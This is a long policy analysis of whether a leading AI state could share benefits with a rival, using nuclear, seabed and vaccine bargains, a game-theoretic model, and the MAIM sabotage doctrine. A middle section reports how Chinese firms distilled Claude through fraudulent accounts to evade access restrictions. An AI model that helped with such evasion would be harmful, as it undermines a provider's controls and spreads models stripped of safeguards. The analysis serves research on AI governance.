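Governments owned the atomic bomb and paid for SDI, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev complained that American cinemas showed almost no Soviet films. Reagan replied that private companies distributed films and the government could not order them to show any. A president today might say something similar about sharing a company's AI models. The government can ban exports fairly easily, but it would probably need new laws or a contract to force a company to share. A rival would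 therefore want binding commitments from both the companies and the state.

AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Britain needed years and huge factories to turn its knowledge of the bomb into weapons, while a state with enough chips could start using a copied model almost immediately. The leader could therefore keep a promise to share more easily, but it could not take the model back afterwards. It might also have less to offer if the rival had already stolen the model or could download one nearly as good.

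The value of catching up may also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains much less from building more of them, so the Soviet Union could eventually become secure without matching every American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI capability stops bringing a strategic advantage. If there is no such point, a rival that received last year's model might still be in danger from a state with a newer one.

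On the other hand, AI gives the leader more to share early. In 1946 nobody knew whether atomic power would be worth much commercially, and it did nothing for the Soviet economy during the talks. AI is already useful in businesses and hospitals, so a rival could start benefiting as soon as it signed an agreement.

We can also learn little from the three offers about whether rivals could agree to limit the risk of an accident. Soviet leaders mainly feared what the United States would do with a technology that worked. Losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the leading state too, so it would have a selfish reason to keep a promise to be careful. But the atomic negotiators had already seen what they were trying to prevent, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while governments may have to agree on AI before they see a comparable disaster.

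## Have states kept bargains that reward restraint?

Since the 1950s, governments have made several bargains in which one side holds back from something dangerous, or hands over something valuable, in return for a reward. Governments have usually delivered small, regular rewards, but large ones that depended on future governments have often stopped early or never started.

### Nuclear power for states that give up the bomb

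Seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest scheme in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953). The nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, would give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower thought governments could begin at once with small amounts, because the scheme did not need a worldwide inspection system first. It would also begin to shrink the stockpiles available for weapons.

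The United States and the Soviet Union shared nuclear material with other countries but did not shrink their own stockpiles. Henry Sokolski, a critic of the programme, writes in Persuasion that the two countries never made any joint contributions and instead built far more weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but Strong's study of Eisenhower's arms control policy describes how, in practice, it became an inspection agency for nuclear deals between individual countries. Those deals moved a lot of dangerous material, with the United States distributing over 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries and the Soviet Union exporting over 11 tons, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

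The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) turned this sharing into an explicit bargain in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to nuclear energy and promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. But the treaty does not specify how much help states must give or by when, and it sets no penalty for giving too little. Article V also promised cheap nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as digging canals, but governments later abandoned the idea.

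Almost every country has joined the NPT, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Many members had little interest in a bomb anyway, or relied on American protection, so the promise of nuclear technology explains only part of the treaty's wide membership. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) finds that most suppliers began to insist on non-proliferation agreements after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt were among the countries that joined partly to get the technology.

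Such conditions work less well when the buyer has other options. A former American official recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that Saudi Arabia repeatedly refused to accept stricter inspections or give up making its own bomb material. Press coverage of the recent US-Saudi nuclear deal mentions neither condition. China has its own strong AI companies, so it could refuse conditions attached to American AI even more easily than Saudi Arabia could refuse the nuclear ones.

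### Did the help spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of apparently harmless help such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) reported a similar pattern for IAEA aid related to making and reprocessing nuclear fuel.

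A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, which may explain part of the pattern. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) also questions how far the pattern extends, comparing countries with and without nuclear power from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a reactor in operation or under construction had a 0.51% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20% for the others. When he counted only working reactors, the chance was lower for countries with nuclear power, at 0.17% against 0.25%. These rates rest on only about 15 decisions to start a programme. Once Miller allowed for differences in wealth and industry, he found no clear link between nuclear power and starting a weapons programme.

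The two results are compatible, because Fuhrmann counted agreements to share nuclear technology and Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but argues that they also attract spies and inspectors and leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so a country that relied on imported fuel could lose its supply if it started a weapons programme.

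Supplying nuclear fuel gives the supplier continuing influence, while training scientists does not. For AI, giving others access to a model running on the leader's computers would be like supplying fuel, and teaching them how to build one would be like training scientists.

### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor that made plutonium and was building two larger ones. It had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994) with the United States, it froze all three reactors. In return, the United States would arrange for a consortium to replace them with two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first new reactor was ready.

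The two governments left the hardest steps until late. The Congressional Research Service (2001) notes that North Korea could wait at least five years before dismantling its old facilities or letting inspectors into suspected waste sites that might have shown how much plutonium it had made. According to the research group NTI, North Korea had to comply fully with its inspection agreement only after the consortium had completed a significant portion of the new reactors.

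The oil arrived, though often late. Congress was sceptical of the deal and had to approve the American contribution. *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, another Congressional Research Service report, put that contribution at about $30 million a year. The reactors would cost far more, about $4.6 billion, with South Korea paying most of it. Builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* estimates that the first reactor would not have run before 2008.

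That October, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its frozen facilities, then expelled the inspectors and declared that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006.

Each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal first, since the Americans were years late with the reactors they had promised and the North Koreans were working on a second route to the bomb. But the plutonium freeze held for eight years under inspection, and North Korea's two larger reactors never operated. The deal did not stop the work on the second route, which took place at sites inspectors could not see.

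### Relief from sanctions for Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, and shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia. After the IAEA confirmed the main steps in January 2016, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

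Iran had moved first, but its oil exports soon recovered. Other benefits came more slowly because large banks still feared American penalties. Iran's national airline had ordered 100 Airbus planes and received three by the time President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. The planes contained American parts, so the United States could stop Airbus, a European company, from delivering the rest. European governments wanted to preserve the deal, but most of their large companies would not risk their American business for it.

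IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the nuclear deal's limits when Trump withdrew from it. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in 2015 that the next president could revoke it. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA estimates would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

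The penalties in the deal were lopsided. If Iran broke its promises, any other party could complain to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could only stop complying.

Modern Ghana's *Nuclear watchdog hails new deal with Iran, but inspections remain on hold* reports that Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" process in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism worked as designed, but Iran did not go back to the limits. It had already lived under severe American sanctions for seven years, so the threat of more put much less pressure on it.

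By then the dispute had turned violent. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites were hit again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim deal. According to The Yeshiva World's *UN Nuclear Agency Boss Says Inspectors Will Visit Iran’s Nuclear Sites*, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions, and both sides would have 60 days to negotiate a broader agreement.

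They had not reached one by mid-November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors, who had worked in Iran almost daily before the first attacks, could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says normal inspections cannot resume under the threat of American attack. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that one of Iran's deputy foreign ministers suggested the agency probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. The attacks destroyed much of Iran's equipment but left outsiders knowing less about its enriched uranium.

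The history of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal gives weak evidence that a bargain can discourage sabotage. Before the deal, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and assassins killed several nuclear scientists. After the United States withdrew, explosions damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and 2021, and an ambush killed the scientist who had led Iran's past weapons work. No comparable attack is publicly known from the years when both sides kept the deal. However, the earlier killings had stopped in 2012, before the main negotiations, so something else may explain part of the lull.

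### Profits from the seabed

Two other agreements deal with sharing a resource rather than limiting a weapon. The *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) declared the minerals of the deep ocean floor the common heritage of mankind. A company that wanted to mine them would have to propose two sites of similar value, and an International Seabed Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The miner might also have to sell its technology to the Enterprise, and member governments would have to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

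Governments agreed to these rules before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, when agreeing to share should be easiest, but everybody already knew which countries had the technology. President Reagan refused to sign, and most industrial countries stayed out. Without them, the International Seabed Authority would have had few miners and little money.

In 1994, a few months before the Convention took effect, governments rewrote the mining rules. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to fund the Enterprise, and they let small groups of industrial countries block the Authority's decisions. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved joining.

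Poorer countries accepted much weaker terms to bring rich countries in, and they have received very little in return. By mid-2025 the Authority had still not finished its rules for commercial mining and had no mining revenue to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, which would bypass the Authority.

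### Virus samples for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Under it, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts with the WHO. A manufacturer might promise to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic and to reserve another 10% for sale at affordable prices. Companies also pay a yearly contribution, set at $28 million in total.

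Most of the yearly money has arrived, but the promised vaccines are not due until there is another flu pandemic. Governments may then want to keep the doses made in their own countries, as happened with COVID-19. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, had restricted exports.

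The WHO's members adopted a legally binding *Pandemic Agreement* in May 2025 to do better in the next pandemic. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the details of the exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and extended the talks. The latest round ended on 13 November with the annex still unfinished, and they reaffirmed their target of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

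The main dispute is whether those who benefit from the viruses will have to pay. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have no guarantee of getting the vaccines. Negotiators also have not settled which pathogens the annex will cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), who follows the talks for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes a draft with a note about possibly excluding flu viruses.

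Under the flu framework, a company signs a contract before it receives a virus, but a company that can download the virus's genetic sequence anonymously may be able to make a vaccine without signing one. Model weights are also files, so a state that handed them over in return for later favours would lose its bargaining power in the same way.

### Which benefits arrived

| Benefit | Size and timing | Who controlled delivery | Cost of not delivering | Result |
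|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear help under the NPT | Unspecified | Supplier governments | None set | Much delivered, but unevenly |
| Oil for North Korea | Small, every year | Mainly Congress | North Korea could end the freeze | Mostly delivered until 2002 |
| Reactors for North Korea | About $4.6 billion, after nine years | An international consortium | North Korea could end the freeze | Never finished |
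| Sanctions relief for Iran | Large, within months | The US president, banks and companies | Iran could resume enrichment | Partly delivered for 28 months |
| Seabed revenue | Unknown, once mining starts | Mining companies and the Authority | None before mining starts | Nothing from mining by mid-2025 |
| Yearly payments for flu preparedness | $28 million a year | Companies | Breach of contract | Mostly delivered |
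| Vaccines in a flu pandemic | At least 10% of a company's output | Companies and their host governments | Breach of contract | Not yet due |

States have most reliably delivered small payments that were due soon, but such payments are weak incentives. Oil worth a few tens of millions of dollars a year did not stop North Korea from pursuing a second route to a nuclear bomb. Persuading a rival not to sabotage a superintelligence project would take much larger benefits, and states have a poor record of delivering those.

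Delivering benefits early can partly make up for their being small. Iran got its main benefit within months, so it had something to lose while the deal lasted. North Korea was supposed to wait nine years for its reactors, and by then President Clinton, whose government had made the deal, was out of office. An agreement on superintelligence should therefore deliver as much as possible in its first year or two. However, the leader will have far less to give in that period than it expects to have later.

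The recipient is also safer if it can withhold something the giver still needs when promised benefits don't arrive. Vaccine makers would keep needing new virus samples from Indonesia because flu viruses keep changing. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium but kept the ability to make more. Enriching more was a slow and dangerous way to retaliate, and it did not bring the Americans back into the deal.

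Approval at home is a harder problem. Clinton and Obama made their deals without a Senate vote, which let them act quickly but made it easier for their successors to walk away. Asking the Senate first is safer for the other side only if the Senate agrees, and it never approved the seabed agreement. Even a ratified treaty isn't permanent. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Senate approval would make an American promise on AI more durable, though not certain, and private companies could still hold up delivery, as banks did with Iran.

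### When the stronger state has to hold back

In most of these bargains, stronger states rewarded weaker ones for restraint. Dennis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which countries that comply with safety rules would get access to its benefits. But in a deal over superintelligence, the leader would have to both provide the benefits and follow the strictest rules. If it broke them, the rival could not punish it by withholding the benefits, because the leader supplies them.

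The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a promise of this kind. Article VI commits its members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no numbers or date. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s and have since shrunk by more than four-fifths, mainly because of the end of the Cold War and treaties between two powers of roughly equal strength. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

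Ukraine's experience is closer to what a rival would have reason to fear. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that within ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send fuel for Ukraine's power stations. The United States would provide $60 million to get the exchange started. Each side could watch the other's shipments. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

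Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in exchange for reactor fuel, which it received, and a promise of restraint. In the *Budapest Memorandum* of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia kept that promise for almost twenty years, then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The memorandum provided for consultations but set no penalty for violations and did not oblige the other signatories to defend Ukraine. Ukraine might not have been able to use the warheads even if it had kept them, but once they were gone it had no means of enforcing the promise.

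## Could sharing speed up the race?

A rival that stopped its own AI work in return for benefits could, like Ukraine, have no way to enforce the promises it had received, unless the benefits left it able to restart that work. But technology that helps it restart also helps it race.

Dennis and colleagues mention that sharing could calm competition by making losing seem less bad. But it could also shorten the leader's lead, and with it the time the leader can spend on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour it examines, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or the other firm catches up. Helping the firm behind could therefore cut the pause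 short.

### A deal that keeps the rival out

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leading state could keep another state out of a dangerous race by sharing some of its discoveries. The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its results come from computer calculations rather than proofs.

The model has two states, a leader and a rival that starts some number of discoveries behind. In each period, either state can do research at a cost of 1. The other quantities are:

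- ν is the chance that a state's research produces a discovery in that period.
- α is what a discovery is worth per period. A state that has it alone gets all of α, and two states that both have it get half each.
- φ is the chance that a state's research causes an accident, which costs both states λ.
- θ is the chance that a discovery at the frontier turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. It stands in here for superintelligence.
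- τ is what the winner gains in every later period, and κ is what the loser loses.
- δ is how much a payoff next period is worth compared with one now.

Under the deal, the rival does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one instead, so the gap between them stays the same. The older discovery causes no new accidents because the leader has already tested it. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes the rival, or the rival starts researching, both states race from then on.

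The leader will be tempted to withhold. Keeping one discovery to itself is worth half of α in every later period, or

(α/2) × δ/(1 − δ).

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, α is 0.9 and δ is 0.95, so withholding gains the leader 0.45 × 19, or 8.55. The leader will share only if the race that follows withholding would harm it by more than that, through the rival's accidents and the risk of losing. The rival will stay out only if it values free knowledge and fewer accidents more than a chance of winning.

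The example also sets ν at 0.4, θ at 0.1, λφ at 0.25, τ at 1 and κ at 4. Solving the game with these numbers gives the following expected totals from future periods. The totals exclude what each state's existing knowledge earns.

| Gap in discoveries | Rival's chance of winning a race | Rival keeps the deal | Rival races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | The rival races |
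| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | The leader withholds |

The deal works only when the rival is two discoveries behind. A rival only one behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three behind, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it won't share. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It depends on high stakes. If the harm from losing were only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would withhold whatever the gap.

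In this example, a rival that is far behind continues its research because ordinary AI is so useful. Even if it has no hope of winning, it gains an expected 3.42 (0.4 × 8.55) from a period of research and loses 1.25, including losses from its own accidents. It would stop only if a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 a period. AI already earns a lot of money, so a Chinese developer would probably have reason to continue even if it thought the race was lost.

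The rival expects to come out behind by 2.4 under the deal, because it knows it will lose the race, and it accepts only because racing would be worse. The model leaves out sabotage, which a rival in that position might prefer to both the deal and racing. The deal also does nothing to slow the leader, and the model doesn't include the risk that the final breakthrough goes wrong. A real agreement would need a separate limit on that risk.

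### Why technology can work where money fails

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can also pay the rival to stay out of the race. The gap between them then grows with every discovery, until the rival is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. As with the staged payments discussed earlier, the rival has reason to act before that point. The leader can foresee this and would stop paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, neither would agree to the deal at the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the rival close enough to resume the race.

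Payment fails in this way when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably still far off. If discoveries come slowly, payments can last long enough to be worth having, and in some cases only payment works.

Sharing can also work when one side can't check on the other. In one version of the model, the rival can do research in secret, although it can't use its discoveries openly and an accident would expose it. Sometimes the rival still gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. But if accidents would do a lot of harm or the breakthrough is far off, the rival may do better by staying honest.

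In another version, the rival can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to share one older discovery at regular intervals instead of one for each new discovery. This can work too, but the rival can't tell an unlucky leader with nothing to share from a dishonest one, so the deal may collapse even when the leader hasn't cheated.

Neither version shows that a deal would survive if neither side could check the other's compliance. The favourable cases also assume that any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. That may be true for years but become false during an intelligence recursion, when cheating would matter most.

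Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and only then did the superpowers add promises to share civilian technology.

### How much a rival can copy

In the worked example, the leader chooses exactly how much knowledge to hand over. With AI, the leader may give away more than it intends, because another developer can train its own model on the answers of the leader's better one. This technique, called *distillation*, requires only access to the better model, not its weights.

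Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude models, which Anthropic does not sell in China. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the companies, MiniMax, redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The Washington think tank CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On a mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6%, and a much smaller one solved 28.9%.

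An Epoch AI writer guesses that copying shrinks a rival's tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times over but doesn't eliminate it. If copying made the rival's chips go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would become a two-and-a-half-fold one. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, also finds that copying preserves selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities.

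A developer at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that answers copied from another model mostly give a new model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. But access to a better model can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in a way that would be useful for this kind of training.

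Nobody has measured the overall effect. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS thinks the companies' persistence shows that copying is worthwhile. Nathan Lambert, whose token estimate CNAS uses, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the impact of the reported campaigns is very mixed. The amount copied also varied widely between companies. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or at most 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length.

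Rivals can also learn from a model without copying its answers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed after somebody had shown it was possible.

This evidence suggests that access gives a rival a real but partial boost. Even that could break a deal like the one above. If the rival used access to copy one extra discovery, the gap would fall from two discoveries to one, and the rival would do better by racing.

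### Other ways sharing could backfire

Sharing technology might spread dangerous abilities as well as speed up the race. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that the Chinese military and police already use models built partly by copying others. Connecting more users to a project may also give spies more chances to steal its model weights.

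However, some of these abilities spread whether or not the leader shares them. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries think powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. A deal with one rival government would add less to this danger than a public release would.

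Promising to pay states to stop racing may also encourage some to join the race or catch up so that they qualify for payment. In the worked example, a rival three discoveries behind gets no deal and expects −8.2 from the race. If it could close the gap to two, it would get a deal worth −2.4. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 5.8, or almost six periods' research costs, to become threatening enough to be offered a deal. A state with no serious AI programme might build one for the same reason.

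The leader could reduce this incentive by fixing each country's share in advance, for example by population, so that speeding up wouldn't increase a state's share. Forethought's plan similarly offers equity to any country that agrees not to train frontier models. But a formula that doesn't account for how threatening a country is might give too little to the country most able to disrupt the project.

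Countries outside the deal could resent it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes who benefits from AI. If the two made a private deal, India and Brazil would still share the risk of an accident. Some excluded countries might speed up their own projects to demand a place in the deal. Others might feel threatened. If the United States gave China better missile defences, for example, Russia might worry that its nuclear deterrent no longer worked.

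A generous offer might also persuade the rival that superintelligence is worth fighting over. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, if an attack is sure to work and the rival gets both shared benefits and a low accident risk, it waits only if it puts the chance of domination below about 27%. Suppose its estimate starts at 20%, but the size of the offer convinces it that the other government expects to win overwhelming power. If its estimate then rises to 30%, the offer has provoked the attack it was supposed to prevent. This is less of a danger if the rival already takes superintelligence seriously, and a small early offer reveals less than a large sudden one.

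Finally, a rival with a stake in the project may object less when the project becomes unsafe. In the same model, with the chance of domination at 20%, a rival with a share of 10 will tolerate an accident risk of up to 9% before it attacks, while one with a share of 30 will tolerate up to 23%. The larger share makes an attack less likely, but it also lets the leader take more risk without provoking one. A government that had invested its citizens' pensions in the project might even lobby against a pause.

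A share of profits gives the rival a reason to want the project finished quickly, but a fixed yearly payment that continued during safety pauses would not. If the leader also agreed to pay more whenever it broke the limit on risk, the rival would profit from exposing dangerous work, although it might also be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

### Which benefits give the rival the least help?

| Benefit | Does it reduce the reason to race? | Does it help the rival race? |
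|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, such as medical AI | Somewhat | Little, unless they help with AI research |
| Older models | Little, if the rival can already match them | Little today, but perhaps a lot during a recursion |
| Supervised access to the best models | Considerably, while it lasts | Yes, through copying and help with research |
| Defensive technology | Considerably, if the rival fears attack | Somewhat |
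| Money | Somewhat | Little, while chips are scarce |

Sharing narrow systems is the best way to give rivals benefits without speeding up their AI development, but the leader has to choose the systems carefully. A system that finds new drugs does little for a rival's AI developers. A system that only writes code is also narrow, but it could speed up all their work.

Sharing older models is harmless today mainly because rivals can already download better ones. If downloadable models are four to seven months behind the newest models, a rival gains almost nothing from an official copy of last year's model. During a fast recursion, however, a model far behind the leader's newest might still be better than anything the rival had. Sharing it would then give the rival a real benefit, but the rival might use it to begin a recursion of its own.

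Supervision can make copying slower and easier to notice. The leader could check who was using its models, limit the number of requests and refuse to show the reasoning behind answers. But limits strict enough to prevent copying would also make access much less useful. Even if a million people made only one request each per day, they would generate more than 4 billion tokens a day at the average length of the exchanges Anthropic reported. Chinese companies already get access through fraudulent accounts, though, so legal access might help them less than it seems and would let the leader see more of what they were doing.

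Defensive technology is attractive to share because it directly eases the fear of domination. There is some precedent for this in the nuclear safety and security cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War (Ding 2024, *Keep your enemies safer*). However, better safety methods can also help a rival race, because a government that had held back for fear of losing control might go ahead once it had the leader's methods for preventing that.

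Money would help China's developers less than chips would, though they could spend some of it on smuggled chips, foreign data centres or China's own chip industry.

No benefit on this list completely separates making the deal last from making the rival more dangerous. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps sharing because the rival could otherwise resume the race, so the help that makes the rival dangerous also sustains the deal. Money and medical AI avoid much of the danger, but they do little to keep the rival able to compete. If the leader stopped providing them after pulling far ahead, the rival would need some other way to make the leader keep its side of the deal.

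## Does such an agreement need the threat of sabotage behind it?

The rival could keep the ability to sabotage the project and use it if the leader stopped sharing benefits or broke the limit on risk. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think this threat must exist from the start, because without it states will not accept inspections or bargain seriously. Critics think the threat is more likely to start a war than to produce an agreement, and some have proposed strategies that depend on it less.

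### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues expect other powers to disable a leading project before it succeeds, out of fear that it will lead to domination or an accident. These powers might begin with covert sabotage and bomb data centres only as a last resort. A leader that expected this would see little point in racing.

MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM works differently. A state sabotages its rival before the danger arrives, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The threat can also deter the leading state even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. The two hope MAIM will keep working for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they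 can verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Companies could protect themselves better, but this would take time and effort they need for the race. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They also want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, to respond in steps, and to let each other check what their projects are doing.

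Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will quickly accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason. A leading state that feared sabotage would have one, because inspections could show its rivals that it was not making a bid for dominance. A rival would also be more willing to sign a deal if it could stop a violation itself. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss sharing benefits, but a leading state whose project was vulnerable to sabotage would have a similar reason to offer them.

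They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran's experience supports only part of their argument. Iran accepted close inspection in 2015 after years of pressure, but shut inspectors out of its main nuclear sites after the bombing of 2025. The threat of an attack may persuade a state to admit inspectors, but carrying out the attack gives it a reason to expel them. Iran was also far weaker than its attackers, whereas neither the United States nor China would be far weaker than the other.

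### Would a rival carry out the threat?

The leading state might be able to deter a rival from sabotaging its project. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The sabotage might also fail or only delay the project.

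A threat to attack a data centre may also sound like a bluff, because such an attack would be far outside accepted behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the danger, and note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different objection. A leader that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is about what it would lose if it defied the threat and was attacked. It might as well continue and hope that the attack never comes or fails.

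Whether they are right depends on what else the leader stands to lose or gain. Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 to the leader, stopping is worth nothing, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. If a sabotaged project is also worth nothing, the leader should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed. But if successful sabotage would cost it a further 50, in destroyed equipment and the risk of war, continuing is worth

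100(1 − q) − 50q.

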